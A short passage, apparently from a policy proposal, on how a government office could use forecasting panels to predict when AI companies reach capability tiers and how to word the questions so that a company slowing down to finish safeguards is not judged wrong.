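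The Forecasting Research Institute already runs such panels, so the office would not have to build one from scratch. The questions would need careful wording, because a company that expects to reach a tier soon may slow down to finish its safeguards, which would make its honest early forecast look wrong. Companies and outsiders should both forecast what will happen if development goes ahead as planned, and the organiser should set aside any forecast based on a plan the company has since changed.
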